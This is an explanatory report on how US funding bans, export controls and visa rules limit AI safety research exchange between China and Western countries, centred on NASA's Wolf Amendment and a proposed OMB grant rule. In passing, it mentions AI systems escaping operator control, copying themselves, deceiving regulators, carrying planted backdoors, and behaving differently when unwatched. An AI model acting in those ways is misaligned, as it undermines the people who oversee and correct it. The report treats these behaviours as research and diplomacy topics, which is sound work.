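# Legal barriers to AI safety research exchange between China and the West

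## What researchers exchange, and which kinds of rule can stop it

AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities and limiting the harm they can do. The United States and China build the most advanced systems, and researchers there and in Britain, Canada and the European Union study how those systems fail. Laws on all sides limit what these researchers may do together. Lawmakers wrote most of those laws with weapons, space technology, trade secrets or public money in mind. The laws usually apply to safety researchers because of their employer, funder or citizenship, or because of what a file contains.

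Some safety work tests whether a new model can help someone discover a pathogen or slip out of its operator's control. Other work is closer to ordinary computer security. When the agent program OpenClaw (an agent is AI software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) raised alarm in China, Tsinghua University and the company Ant Group published a security framework for it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released an audit tool, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Safety work also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that this makes a model both safer and better at its job. The border between safety work and product development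 is therefore not always clear.

### Who does the research

In the West, much of this work happens inside the companies that build the models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities such as Oxford and Berkeley have large groups, as does Mila, an institute in Montreal. Specialist firms such as Apollo Research in London test models for the companies. Britain has a government body for this work, the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025.

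Chinese safety research relies more on universities and state-backed institutes, such as Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field and runs its own safety tests, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier (the most advanced) models in the six months before May 2024. Its monthly count was about 36 in June 2025 and had reached 57 by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). If Concordia counted the same way throughout, output nearly quadrupled in two years.

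The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, is the closest thing China has to a government testing body. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes its platform for scoring models on gender bias, violent content, "public order and morality" and similar matters, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers its invitation to Chinese companies to register for this year's round. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to the Western safety institutes. None of these bodies has clear authority over the testing of frontier models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine Chinese ministries, agencies and networks with a stake in such testing. It describes the American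 side as not much clearer, since a June 2026 executive order started a voluntary, classified testing process that several agencies want to run. A Western institute may therefore have trouble finding a Chinese counterpart even where no law prevents an exchange.

### Five kinds of knowledge

*Published methods* are the techniques, results and arguments that researchers put in papers for anyone to read. The OpenClaw framework is one.

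Researchers exchange *code and model weights*. Britain's institute publishes a testing toolkit called Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation publishes one called Project Moonshot. Weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model. When a developer publishes them as "open weights", anyone can download the model, run it and examine its internals. Chinese companies often publish theirs. Maxwell (2026) mentions in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. A safety researcher in California can study the open versions of Qwen without asking anyone in China. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

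*Hazardous test material* is harder to share. To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a team needs questions whose correct answers are dangerous, an answer key, and techniques for getting the model's best performance. All of these could help someone who wants to cause harm. Bucknall and colleagues note that such techniques can also improve a model directly. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. A reliable score for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a target. A study of what AI could do to a country's power grid or networks may need details of those systems that no government would give a rival.

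*Reports of incidents* record what went wrong with a system, in testing or in use. Public incident databases draw on news articles, so they miss whatever a company keeps to itself. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could start by agreeing on what counts as an incident.

*Know-how* is practical knowledge that people hold, such as which test gave misleading results, which safeguard looked good on paper but failed, and how a regulator's staff actually check a model. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks Americans could learn something of this sort from China, which has run a system of mandatory registration and testing for four years. Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, adds that a long conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought hard about a danger, which a written assurance cannot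 do.

### The channels

Most published methods appear in papers, some of which Chinese and Western researchers write together. Up to 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data, American safety researchers had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, though most American papers had no foreign author.

Researchers also meet at conferences and on visits. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that CnAISDA hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, in Shanghai. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson joined Chinese speakers at Concordia's own forum there in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to safety, and the organisation also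 met technology companies in New York and Washington. According to Maxwell, the American researchers mostly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

Joint projects so far tend to be surveys of existing knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI as a contributor, alongside researchers from Oxford, Berkeley and the Alan Turing Institute. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report on managing frontier risks, led by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, with about 40 experts. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and the international network of such institutes has run a trial testing exercise, but that network had no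 Chinese member when it began in November 2024. Joint testing is also the form of exchange that would transfer hazardous material and know-how at the same time.

Researchers also take part in diplomacy. In a track-two dialogue, researchers and former officials from rival states meet without speaking for their governments. The best known in this field is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recount that its participants agreed in Beijing on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without permission and deceiving regulators. Official talks have gone less smoothly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the lack of progress in the first round, held in Geneva in May 2024, to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical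 experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, rate this agreement as the most significant result.

After Geneva, the talks stopped for two years, until Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). In September they agreed to a regular dialogue, with a round due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). That channel could in principle carry knowledge that no company publishes. But as of 17 November neither government had said publicly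 who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Three days later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs, in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), found no further detail about them in China's short record of the meeting.

### Why governments restrict contact, and why researchers want more

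Governments fear that a rival will put shared knowledge to military use, that a visitor or partner will steal information nobody meant to share, and that ordinary collaboration will strengthen a competitor. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, calls Chinese systems "a serious and growing threat" and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. Bucknall and colleagues add the risk of sabotage, since a partner with access to a shared system could plant a backdoor. They also write that ventures like the research laboratory Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998 gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost. The same laboratory produced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that helped the whole field advance, including American companies. Whether safety knowledge in particular helps a rival is disputed.

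Researchers who want more contact point out that nobody in either country yet knows how to keep AI systems safe as they grow more powerful. A breakthrough could come from either side, and a failure in one country can do damage in the other. Sheehan also worries that leaders who hear nothing about the other side's precautions will assume there are none and race harder. During the Cold War, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised firing of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a case where the leader gained by giving technology away. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), some former American officials recommend safety talks because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Although this is a good argument in Washington, it presumably gives Beijing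 a reason for caution.

### What each kind of rule acts on

Concordia's trip to San Francisco helps distinguish the rules, because small changes to the trip would each have triggered a different one.

If the hosts had been NASA scientists, a rule on *public money* would have applied. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a clause in yearly US spending laws, has barred NASA from bilateral work with China unless it meets certain conditions. OpenAI is a private company spending its own funds, so the clause does not apply to it.

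If the guests had come from an organisation on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, the hosts would have faced a rule on *named partners*. Nobody may send controlled goods, software or technology to a listed organisation without a licence. The US government keeps several similar lists, which differ a good deal in what they forbid.

Under rules on *the content sent*, an engineer in California could break US export law by giving a Chinese visitor controlled technical data, even if the visitor's employer is not on any list and the data never leaves the state. China also has export controls, and introduced new ones on AI in 2026.

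Rules on *paid or professional services* come mainly from sanctions law. If one of the guests had been on the Treasury's sanctions list, a consulting fee or a training session could have been an offence, even on a harmless subject. Rules on *the movement of people* can stop an exchange before any of the other rules apply, because a consulate can refuse a visa and Chinese authorities can prevent their own experts from travelling.

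These rules restrict some of the five kinds of knowledge more than others. US export controls exempt research meant for open publication, so researchers can share a finished paper across borders, but a funding ban can prevent two people from writing it together. Hazardous test material is not exempt, because nobody intends to publish it. Sharing know-how requires people to meet in person, so visa rules can apply first, and most of the other rules can apply once they start talking.

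Researchers have to work out which rules apply. Universities typically ask their staff to check a foreign partner against sanctions lists, look into military ties and consult the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. Bucknall and colleagues complain that little of this guidance deals with any particular technology. An AI researcher who cannot tell whether a test set counts as controlled may well decide not to send it, even if the law allows it. Lawyers call this over-compliance, and it cannot be detected by reading the statutes.

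### How binding, and for how long

American rules also differ in who can change them. A *statute* is an act of Congress. It stays in force until Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down or it expires under its own terms. An *appropriations rider* is a condition that Congress attaches to a spending law. It has the full force of law, but it governs only the money in that law and lapses with it unless Congress includes it again the next year. A *regulation* is a rule that an agency makes under powers a statute gives it. Breaking one can mean fines or prison, but the agency can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and the Commerce Department can change export rules without the public comment period that most regulations require. An *agency policy* is weaker than a regulation. It is an instruction to the agency's own staff or a term in its grants, and a new director can withdraw it quickly.

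Presidential orders are about as fragile. Camp and Bachman describe how President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on safe AI in January 2025, while the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress had passed at the start of 2021, remained law.

These words are used differently in Europe. A European Union "regulation" is itself a law, normally passed by the Parliament and the member governments, and it binds directly in every member state. The EU's AI Act and its export-control law are both regulations in this sense, and no agency can rewrite either one alone.

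## The Wolf Amendment and fifteen years of restricted space cooperation

The Wolf Amendment is an appropriations rider, so Congress has had to pass it again every year since April 2011. It is named after Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who then chaired the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China*, Wolf had long opposed cooperation with China because of its human-rights abuses. In a foreword to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), a report on how NASA has enforced the ban, Wolf also calls it "unconscionable" to spend billions in public money on research and then share the results with a country that steals technology. A congressional investigation had already alleged in 1999 that China had stolen designs for nuclear warheads and that American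 satellite makers had passed on information useful for missiles.

Both parties have renewed the ban. The latest version passed in January 2026 as part of a larger spending bill, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Few members would have voted down the whole bill over one clause, so these margins are weak evidence of support for the ban itself. That law covered the year to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap law then extended funding to 11 December. Stopgap laws normally carry the old conditions forward, so the ban was presumably still in force in early December 2026.

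### What the clause forbids

The current wording appears in Section 526 of the bill printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). It binds NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science. Some earlier versions also named the National Space Council, a White House body that coordinates space policy, but the 2026 version does not.

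Neither NASA nor OSTP may use money from the Act to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company. The ban also covers designing and planning a bilateral programme. NASA also may not host official Chinese visitors at any site it owns or uses.

The same Act funds the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Section 526 does not mention the institute. Commerce only has to send Congress a quarterly report on its employees' official trips to China, a requirement that also applies to NASA and the National Science Foundation. An AI tester from the centre could therefore fly to Shanghai to meet a Chinese counterpart without breaching the Wolf Amendment, but a colleague from OSTP who wanted to join the trip would be subject to the ban.

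The ban affects many people who work for neither NASA nor the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. NASA writes the restriction into its grants, and a university that accepts the money certifies that the project involves no collaboration with China.

Congress did not define "bilateral". The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) reads the clause as covering only arrangements that are two-sided and in some sense cooperative. On that reading, OSTP could keep its seat on the committee that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies even though the committee sometimes negotiates terms with a Chinese buyer, because imposing conditions on a company is not cooperating with it.

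Since at least March 2013, NASA has published a more practical test as a set of questions and answers. As the Select Committee on China summarises it, most cases depend on which institutions the participants belong to and whether a third country takes part.

| Activity | May NASA money support it? |
|---|---|
| A paper whose authors all work at American or Chinese institutions | No, even if no money changes hands between them |
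| A paper with a further author from a third country | Possibly, because it may count as multilateral |
| Work by a Chinese citizen with no tie to a Chinese institution | Yes |
| Attending a large international conference in China | Generally yes |
| General scientific conversation with a Chinese colleague | Yes, until it turns into collaboration |
| Using Chinese data that anyone can download | Yes |
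| Signing an agreement with a Chinese organisation to obtain data | No |

Some cases do not fit this test well. In 2019 researchers at the University of Houston and a radar laboratory at Xidian University published a paper that used Japanese satellite data. The Select Committee doubts that freely available data from a third country should make such work multilateral. It also lists a NASA-funded paper written with the University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo. The campus is a joint venture with the British university and operates under Chinese law. Another paper had two authors who appeared to be working at Texas A&M University but also gave Chinese affiliations.

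The Select Committee defends the exemption for multilateral work as a way for NASA to keep working with trusted partners. The exemption also matters because China belongs to many of the scientific projects and United Nations committees in which Americans take part. If the ban covered these, China could push Americans out of a project simply by joining it. The campaign group Stand Up for Science makes much the same argument against a 2026 White House proposal that would also restrict multilateral work, according to *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026).

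A scientist in Colorado and another in Beijing may not use NASA money to write a paper together, but the exemption may allow it if a colleague in Toronto joins them, even though the scientist in Beijing learns the same things either way. Under a similar rule for AI safety, American and Chinese researchers could both have worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, but two of its contributors, one from each country, would have needed an exception to write a paper together.

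### The exception procedure

In 2011 the only way to get an exception was for Congress to pass a later law that specifically authorised the activity. That route still exists, but Congress has since added a second one that needs no new law. It works as follows:

1. NASA or OSTP consults the FBI about the activity it is planning.
2. The agency certifies that the activity poses no risk of giving China or a Chinese-owned company technology, data or other information "with national security or economic security implications".
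3. It also certifies that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human-rights violations.
4. At least 30 days before the activity, it sends the certification to the FBI and to the appropriations committees of both houses of Congress, with the purpose, agenda, main participants, place and dates.

Under the 2026 wording, the agency certifies and only has to consult the FBI, although Wolf's foreword and the Select Committee both describe the FBI as the certifying body. The committees receive a notice but need not vote on it. NASA could therefore legally proceed over the FBI's objection, but doing so would be risky for its administrator because the same committees decide NASA's budget.

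The "no risk" standard is severe because it leaves no room to weigh a small risk against a large benefit, and much useful technical data has some economic value.

NASA told Congress in 2026 that it had made fewer than 50 certifications since the ban began, or about three a year. They covered conferences, meetings and some joint work in science and aeronautics. According to an analysis quoted by Zhang, the bureaucracy "heavily discourages NASA leadership from proposing US-China projects". The low count is consistent with that explanation, but also with NASA wanting few projects with China. A record of refusals would be better evidence of the bureaucracy's effect. In February 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees, Senator Grassley and Representative Moolenaar, asked the FBI how many requests it had handled since fiscal 2015 and what became of them, according to the Washington Examiner's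 *Congress investigates NASA over funding 'bilateral collaboration' with CCP*. Those figures would still exclude projects that managers dropped before contacting the FBI.

### The dispute of 2011

Three weeks into the ban, OSTP broke it or, in the Justice Department's view, lawfully disregarded it. Between 6 and 10 May 2011, OSTP's director, John Holdren, took part in two sets of talks with Chinese officials in Washington. The first was a dialogue on innovation policy with China's science minister, at which the Americans hoped to persuade China to drop procurement and patent policies they considered discriminatory. The Treasury and the State Department convened the second, a broad economic and strategic dialogue, where Holdren spoke about climate science and other topics. OSTP also hosted a dinner and invited six Chinese guests. It calculated that these activities cost about $3,500, including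 the time of nine employees.

The day after the talks ended, Wolf complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's legal opinion, *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011), published that October, concluded that OSTP had violated both the ban and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has given them. Congress had given OSTP nothing for bilateral dealings with China, so any spending on them violated the Act.

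OSTP argued that the ban was unconstitutional but did not deny that the talks fell under it. GAO declined to rule on the ban's constitutionality. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, told a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs (2011) that only the courts could strike down a law, so GAO would apply this one as written until a court did. GAO knew of no court that had reviewed the clause.

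The Justice Department had already sided with OSTP in its opinion of 19 September. It reasoned that the President has exclusive power to conduct diplomacy, which includes choosing when to talk, what to talk about and whom to send. Congress may refuse to fund many things, the department argued, but it may not use a spending condition to control a power that it could not control directly. Holdren was the President's chosen representative, and a 1979 science agreement with China named OSTP as the American agent. The department concluded that the ban was void wherever it would stop such talks. It applied the same reasoning to preparation, travel, translation, small gifts and dinners, and to OSTP's support for a working group of experts from American and Chinese companies and universities, so far as the group supplied information that the negotiators needed.

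The department left the rest of the ban in place. Congress could still stop OSTP from spending money on work that was not diplomatic, such as carrying out a finished agreement. For example, if OSTP and China agreed on energy efficiency targets, Congress could refuse to fund OSTP's part in a conference where American businesses worked out how to meet them. But it could not stop OSTP from studying how well the agreement was working in order to prepare for the next round of talks.

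These two findings conflict less than they seem to. GAO presumed the ban was valid and worked out what it covered, while the Justice Department found it invalid as applied to most of what OSTP had done. Each was also defending its own branch of government. In October, SpaceNews reported, Wolf asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account" for conduct that the department's own lawyers had just declared lawful.

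The dispute matters for AI because the ban still names OSTP, which helps to make American AI policy. If the President sent its director to AI talks with China, then under the Justice Department's reasoning the office could negotiate, prepare papers, consult outside experts and later review whether China had complied with any agreement. A joint testing programme, in which staff of both governments ran the same experiments on a model, looks more like implementing an agreement, so Congress could probably forbid OSTP to fund it. A channel for reporting AI incidents is harder to classify, because an official who passes a warning to a foreign government is plainly doing diplomacy, but one who maintains a shared technical database may not be.

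On GAO's reading, all of this would need a certification unless the talks were multilateral. It is hard to see how anyone could certify that a technical discussion of AI carried no risk of passing on useful information. The simplest solution is for another department to lead and pay for the talks. GAO's finding concerned only OSTP's part in the 2011 talks, and the ban does not bind the State Department, the Treasury or Commerce. The ban is therefore unlikely to stop AI talks with China, though it could keep the President's science advisers out of them.

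### What NASA did in practice

In 2013 NASA's Ames Research Center refused to admit Chinese nationals to a conference on Kepler, the agency's planet-hunting telescope. Some senior American astronomers withdrew in protest, a few with their entire research groups, and Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called the ban "deplorable". Wolf, who had written the law, then told NASA's administrator in a letter that the agency had misread it. He said it restricted bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese companies, not international conferences. NASA reversed the decision that October and admitted that it had been wrong to bar individuals who did not represent their government. This was a clear case of over-compliance, though the officials at Ames had some reason to be nervous. Wolf had been pressing NASA over lax security for some time, and in the same year a review ordered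 by Congress found serious problems in the agency's security culture.

The exception procedure allowed a modest form of cooperation in 2019. China's Chang'e 4 had just made the first landing on the far side of the Moon, and NASA wanted to photograph the lander and its rover with the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which was already orbiting the Moon. NASA sent Congress the certification, coordinated with the Chinese and published the resulting data for researchers around the world.

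Moon rocks were a harder case because American scientists wanted to study samples that China held. Chang'e 5 brought back samples from the near side in December 2020, and China invited applications from abroad in 2023. Late that year NASA certified that scientists with NASA grants could apply. In April 2025 China chose seven foreign institutions to receive samples, including Brown University and Stony Brook University. The certification covered only Chang'e 5, so when Chang'e 6 returned with the first rocks from the far side in June 2024, NASA had to consult its lawyers again about what the ban allowed.

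In September 2025 NASA barred Chinese nationals from its buildings and computer networks, including people with valid US visas who had been working with the agency. Bethany Stevens, NASA's press secretary, confirmed the restrictions and said they were meant to keep the agency's work secure. This agency policy went further than the Wolf Amendment requires, because NASA's guidance on the amendment does not bar anyone for citizenship alone.

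The procedure's 30-day notice period is too long for warnings about satellite collisions, because two satellites may be only days from a close approach. NASA sends these warnings to China anyway. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, said in October 2025 that the agency had for years told the Chinese when a collision looked possible and offered to move its own satellite. The Chinese space agency had just initiated contact for the first time, to say it would move its satellite instead. On a literal reading, "coordinate bilaterally in any way" covers such messages, so NASA must either have certified them in advance or decided that Congress did not mean to include safety warnings. The Wolf Amendment does not bind the Chinese agency, so American law cannot explain why China took so long to send a warning of its own.

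### The effect on joint papers and missions

The best numbers on joint papers come from the Select Committee, which wanted to show that NASA had enforced the ban too weakly. Its staff searched Dimensions, a database of scientific publications, for papers that acknowledged NASA and whose authors all belonged to American or Chinese institutions. They found more than 2,000 from the past ten years. They then checked the author lists and acknowledgements by hand, excluding papers with very long author lists and papers that had only used NASA's public data. This left hundreds of papers that cited a NASA grant or stated that NASA had funded the research.

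The papers' subjects include tides, air pollution, robot swarms and solar cells. Some authors worked for NASA. A 2020 paper on plasma physics, for example, had one author at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and others at the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with close ties to the Chinese military.

Bilateral papers clearly continued after the ban, but it is less certain how many of them broke the law. Scientists often thank all their funders, so a NASA grant in the acknowledgements does not prove that NASA money paid for the joint part of the work. The Select Committee concedes this for a Purdue University paper that mentioned a NASA programme but no grant number. However, it generally treats an acknowledgement of NASA funding as strong evidence that the joint work fell under the grant.

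The count also cannot show how many papers the ban prevented. Estimating that would require figures from before 2011 and a comparison group, such as scientists in the same fields with grants from the National Science Foundation, which the ban does not cover. If NASA's grantees wrote fewer papers with Chinese colleagues after 2011 and the comparison group did not, the difference would be a fair measure of the ban's effect. The committee's search, however, covered only NASA and began with papers from 2015. Without the total number of NASA-funded papers, it is also unclear whether "hundreds" is a large or tiny share.

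NASA and the Chinese space agency have flown no joint missions since 2011, but they had no tradition of joint missions before then either.

The ban restricts what NASA may spend, so universities face legal risk indirectly, through the certifications they make. If a certification is false, the government may be able to recover up to three times its loss under the False Claims Act. In December 2024 the University of Delaware settled a civil case over a NASA grant, in which the Justice Department alleged that it had failed to disclose a professor's post at a Chinese university, membership of a Chinese talent programme and Chinese research funding. In February 2026 Grassley and Moolenaar wrote to NASA about a paper that acknowledged NASA funding and whose authors were all at Stanford or Chinese institutions. NASA reviewed the grant, which it had awarded to Arizona State University with Stanford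 as a partner, and concluded that several certifications of "no Chinese collaboration" appeared to be false.

NASA has since set up a research-security office, begun using software to find undisclosed ties and revised its grant terms. Moolenaar praised the agency's "concrete steps" in the Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026). The central prohibition has barely changed since 2011, but a scientist with a NASA grant probably faces closer checks in late 2026 than ever before. Most of the fifteen-year record therefore comes from a period when few people checked compliance with the ban.

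### Protection, or a push to build alone

The ban's supporters believe it kept American knowledge away from the Chinese military. The Select Committee argues that China runs its civilian, commercial and military space programmes as one system, so whatever NASA shares with a Chinese university may reach the armed forces. It adds that China takes more than it gives, and points out that it has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers.

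These are reasons to expect a ban to protect something, but there is little evidence that this one did. Such evidence would have to identify a technology that China could have obtained by working with NASA and did not obtain any other way. The committee's examples are mostly contacts that went ahead despite the ban. According to the committee, the Delaware professor was also the scientific lead on a project to build a small Chinese radar satellite, and the two lines of work seem to have overlapped in time. The committee raises the question of whether US-funded research helped the satellite but does not answer it. American export controls also covered rockets and satellites before 2011, so the ban could have added protection only where those controls would have fallen short.

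Critics say the ban sped up China's drive for independence in space, as Makena Young of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in 2019. China has since built a modern space station, Tiangong, collected samples from the far side of the Moon that no other country has matched, and made plans for a permanent settlement there by 2040, according to CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026). Chinese experts told Global Times, in *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), that American curbs on joint research were unlikely to do fatal damage to Chinese science and could backfire. Global Times is a state newspaper, and the Chinese government has an interest in convincing Washington of this.

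The dates do not support the critics' claim very well. In 1992, China approved a crewed space programme that was to end in a space station. It launched its first small test station in September 2011, five months after the ban began, so it must have designed and built that station before the ban. China has not worked entirely alone either, since it has invited foreign scientists to use Tiangong and lent Moon rocks to laboratories abroad.

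The ban may still have prevented a joint programme, in which China might have had less reason to develop everything itself and Americans would have seen more of how China's programme worked. Rivals had cooperated in space before, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975, during the Cold War. The Select Committee replies that contact reduces misunderstanding only when both sides are open, and that China is not. CNN also found Chinese aerospace development so secretive that it was hard to say for certain which country was ahead. That secrecy can be seen as a reason to keep a distance or as partly a result of doing so.

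Both claims are too strong. China became a leading space power with the ban in place, so whatever the ban protected was not decisive, and China would very probably have become one without it. The harm to American scientists is easier to see, and it grows as China advances. NASA led in most areas of space research in 2011, and its scientists lost little by avoiding China. As of 2026, China owns the only rocks ever brought back from the far side of the Moon, and NASA must certify that there is no risk before an American geologist can use a NASA grant to work on them with the Chinese space agency.

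## Extending the funding ban beyond NASA

The Wolf Amendment binds only NASA and a small part of the White House, so it does not cover most federal research spending. On 29 May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a similar ban for grants from every federal agency. The ban is one short section (2 CFR 200.220) in a rewrite of the general rules for federal grants. Congress has blocked the rewrite until 11 December 2026. Since the start of 2025, members of Congress have also put forward at least three bills with the same aim, but none has become law.

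### What the proposed rule forbids

OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would stop grant recipients from spending federal money on any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign country or entity. The ban would apply to research costs, technical assistance, travel and indirect costs (the part of a grant that helps a university pay for buildings, shared equipment and administration).

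A covered country is one that a statute, executive order or other federal law designates as a foreign adversary, as a "country of particular concern", or as subject to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defence or intelligence. China qualifies because the Commerce Department's rules name it as a foreign adversary. It is much less clear which other countries qualify, because OMB did not attach a list. American religious freedom law already uses "country of particular concern" for governments that persecute believers, and OMB did not explain whether it meant those. Cole Donovan of Stand Up for Science, who used to work on international science at the White House and the State Department, thinks the definition could even include allies. Zhang reports that he pointed to limits on semiconductor exports that the Biden administration placed on 17 European Union countries near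 the end of its term.

A covered entity is one that a covered country owns or controls, that acts on such a country's behalf, or that has ties to its military, intelligence or security services. It also includes any organisation that a federal agency has listed as an "entity of particular concern". Most Chinese universities are public, so state ownership alone would probably make Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the Chinese Academy of Sciences covered entities, even if a given laboratory does no military work. It is less clear whether a private company such as Ant Group would be covered.

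OMB did not define "collaboration". Congress also left "bilateral" undefined in the Wolf Amendment, but NASA has at least published answers to common questions. A grant holder reading section 200.220 could not be sure whether it covers writing a paper with a Chinese colleague, helping them run code, or speaking on the same panel.

An agency could grant an exception if a statute expressly authorises the activity, or if the agency's head or a designee finds that it poses no risk to national security and is in the national interest. A university that broke the rule might have to repay costs or lose the grant. OMB also proposed letting agencies help private parties who sue grant recipients for breaking the terms of their grants.

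### How it differs from the NASA ban

| | NASA ban | Proposed grant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Condition in a yearly spending law | Regulation with no end date |
| Money | All spending under that law by the few agencies the ban names | Grants and similar awards from federal agencies generally |
| Foreign partners | China and Chinese-owned companies | All covered countries and entities |
| Kind of cooperation | Bilateral only | Bilateral or multilateral |
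| Exceptions | The agency certifies that there is no risk, consults the FBI and notifies Congress 30 days ahead | The agency's head or a designee finds no security risk and a national interest |

OMB cites the Wolf Amendment as its main precedent and says the proposed rule would apply such restrictions consistently. But Zhang notes that the two have little in common beyond their purpose. The proposed rule covers far more countries and agencies, and it removes the exemption for multilateral work, on which most of NASA's remaining contact with Chinese scientists depends.

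The rule is narrower in one respect, because it covers the money agencies award to others but not what they spend on their own staff. A tester at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could still use the centre's budget to run an experiment with a Chinese institute, but a university working under a Commerce Department grant would need an exception to join.

Exceptions would also be simpler to grant, since the agency would not have to consult the FBI or warn Congress. However, NASA has made only about three certifications a year, while agencies that fund tens of thousands of projects could face many requests. OMB set no deadline for answering them.

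### One Chinese co-author in a team from five countries

Suppose researchers at Berkeley, Oxford, Mila in Montreal, the National University of Singapore and Tsinghua want to build a test of whether an AI model behaves differently when it has evidence that nobody is watching. A federal grant pays for the Berkeley group, and each of the other groups has its own funding. One author is from Tsinghua.

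If the grant came from NASA, the team could argue that the work was multilateral and go ahead. Under section 200.220, that argument would not help. China is a covered country, Tsinghua is a state university, and a joint research project is a collaboration on any ordinary reading. The Berkeley group could not use its grant to pay for the salaries, the trip to a project meeting in Singapore or the related overheads, even though no American money went to Tsinghua and the team meant to publish everything.

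Berkeley could ask its funding agency for an exception. To grant one, the agency would have to find that the project posed no risk to national security. That would be a difficult finding for an official who may know little about AI and would take the blame if something went wrong.

The university could also pay for its share with private money, since OMB confirms that the rule would not restrict collaborations paid for with non-federal funds. This is awkward in practice because federal grants may already pay the same doctoral students and support the same computing cluster, so the university would have to keep records showing that no federal money supported the project.

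Otherwise someone has to leave the team. A team of five authors might well drop the one from Tsinghua to keep Berkeley. But it could equally continue without the Americans, in which case Tsinghua would learn just as much and Berkeley would learn less. Stand Up for Science expects the second outcome in fields such as physics, where a collaboration may have over a thousand partners who will not all withdraw to suit one country.

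Whether the ban applied would depend partly on who employed the Chinese researcher and who funded the American partner. A Chinese citizen employed by the University of Toronto would not trigger it simply by being Chinese. Nor would it apply if the American partner were Anthropic, using its own money. The ban would therefore mainly restrict American universities, which are the natural partners for Chinese safety researchers, many of whom also work at universities.

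### The arguments over the rule

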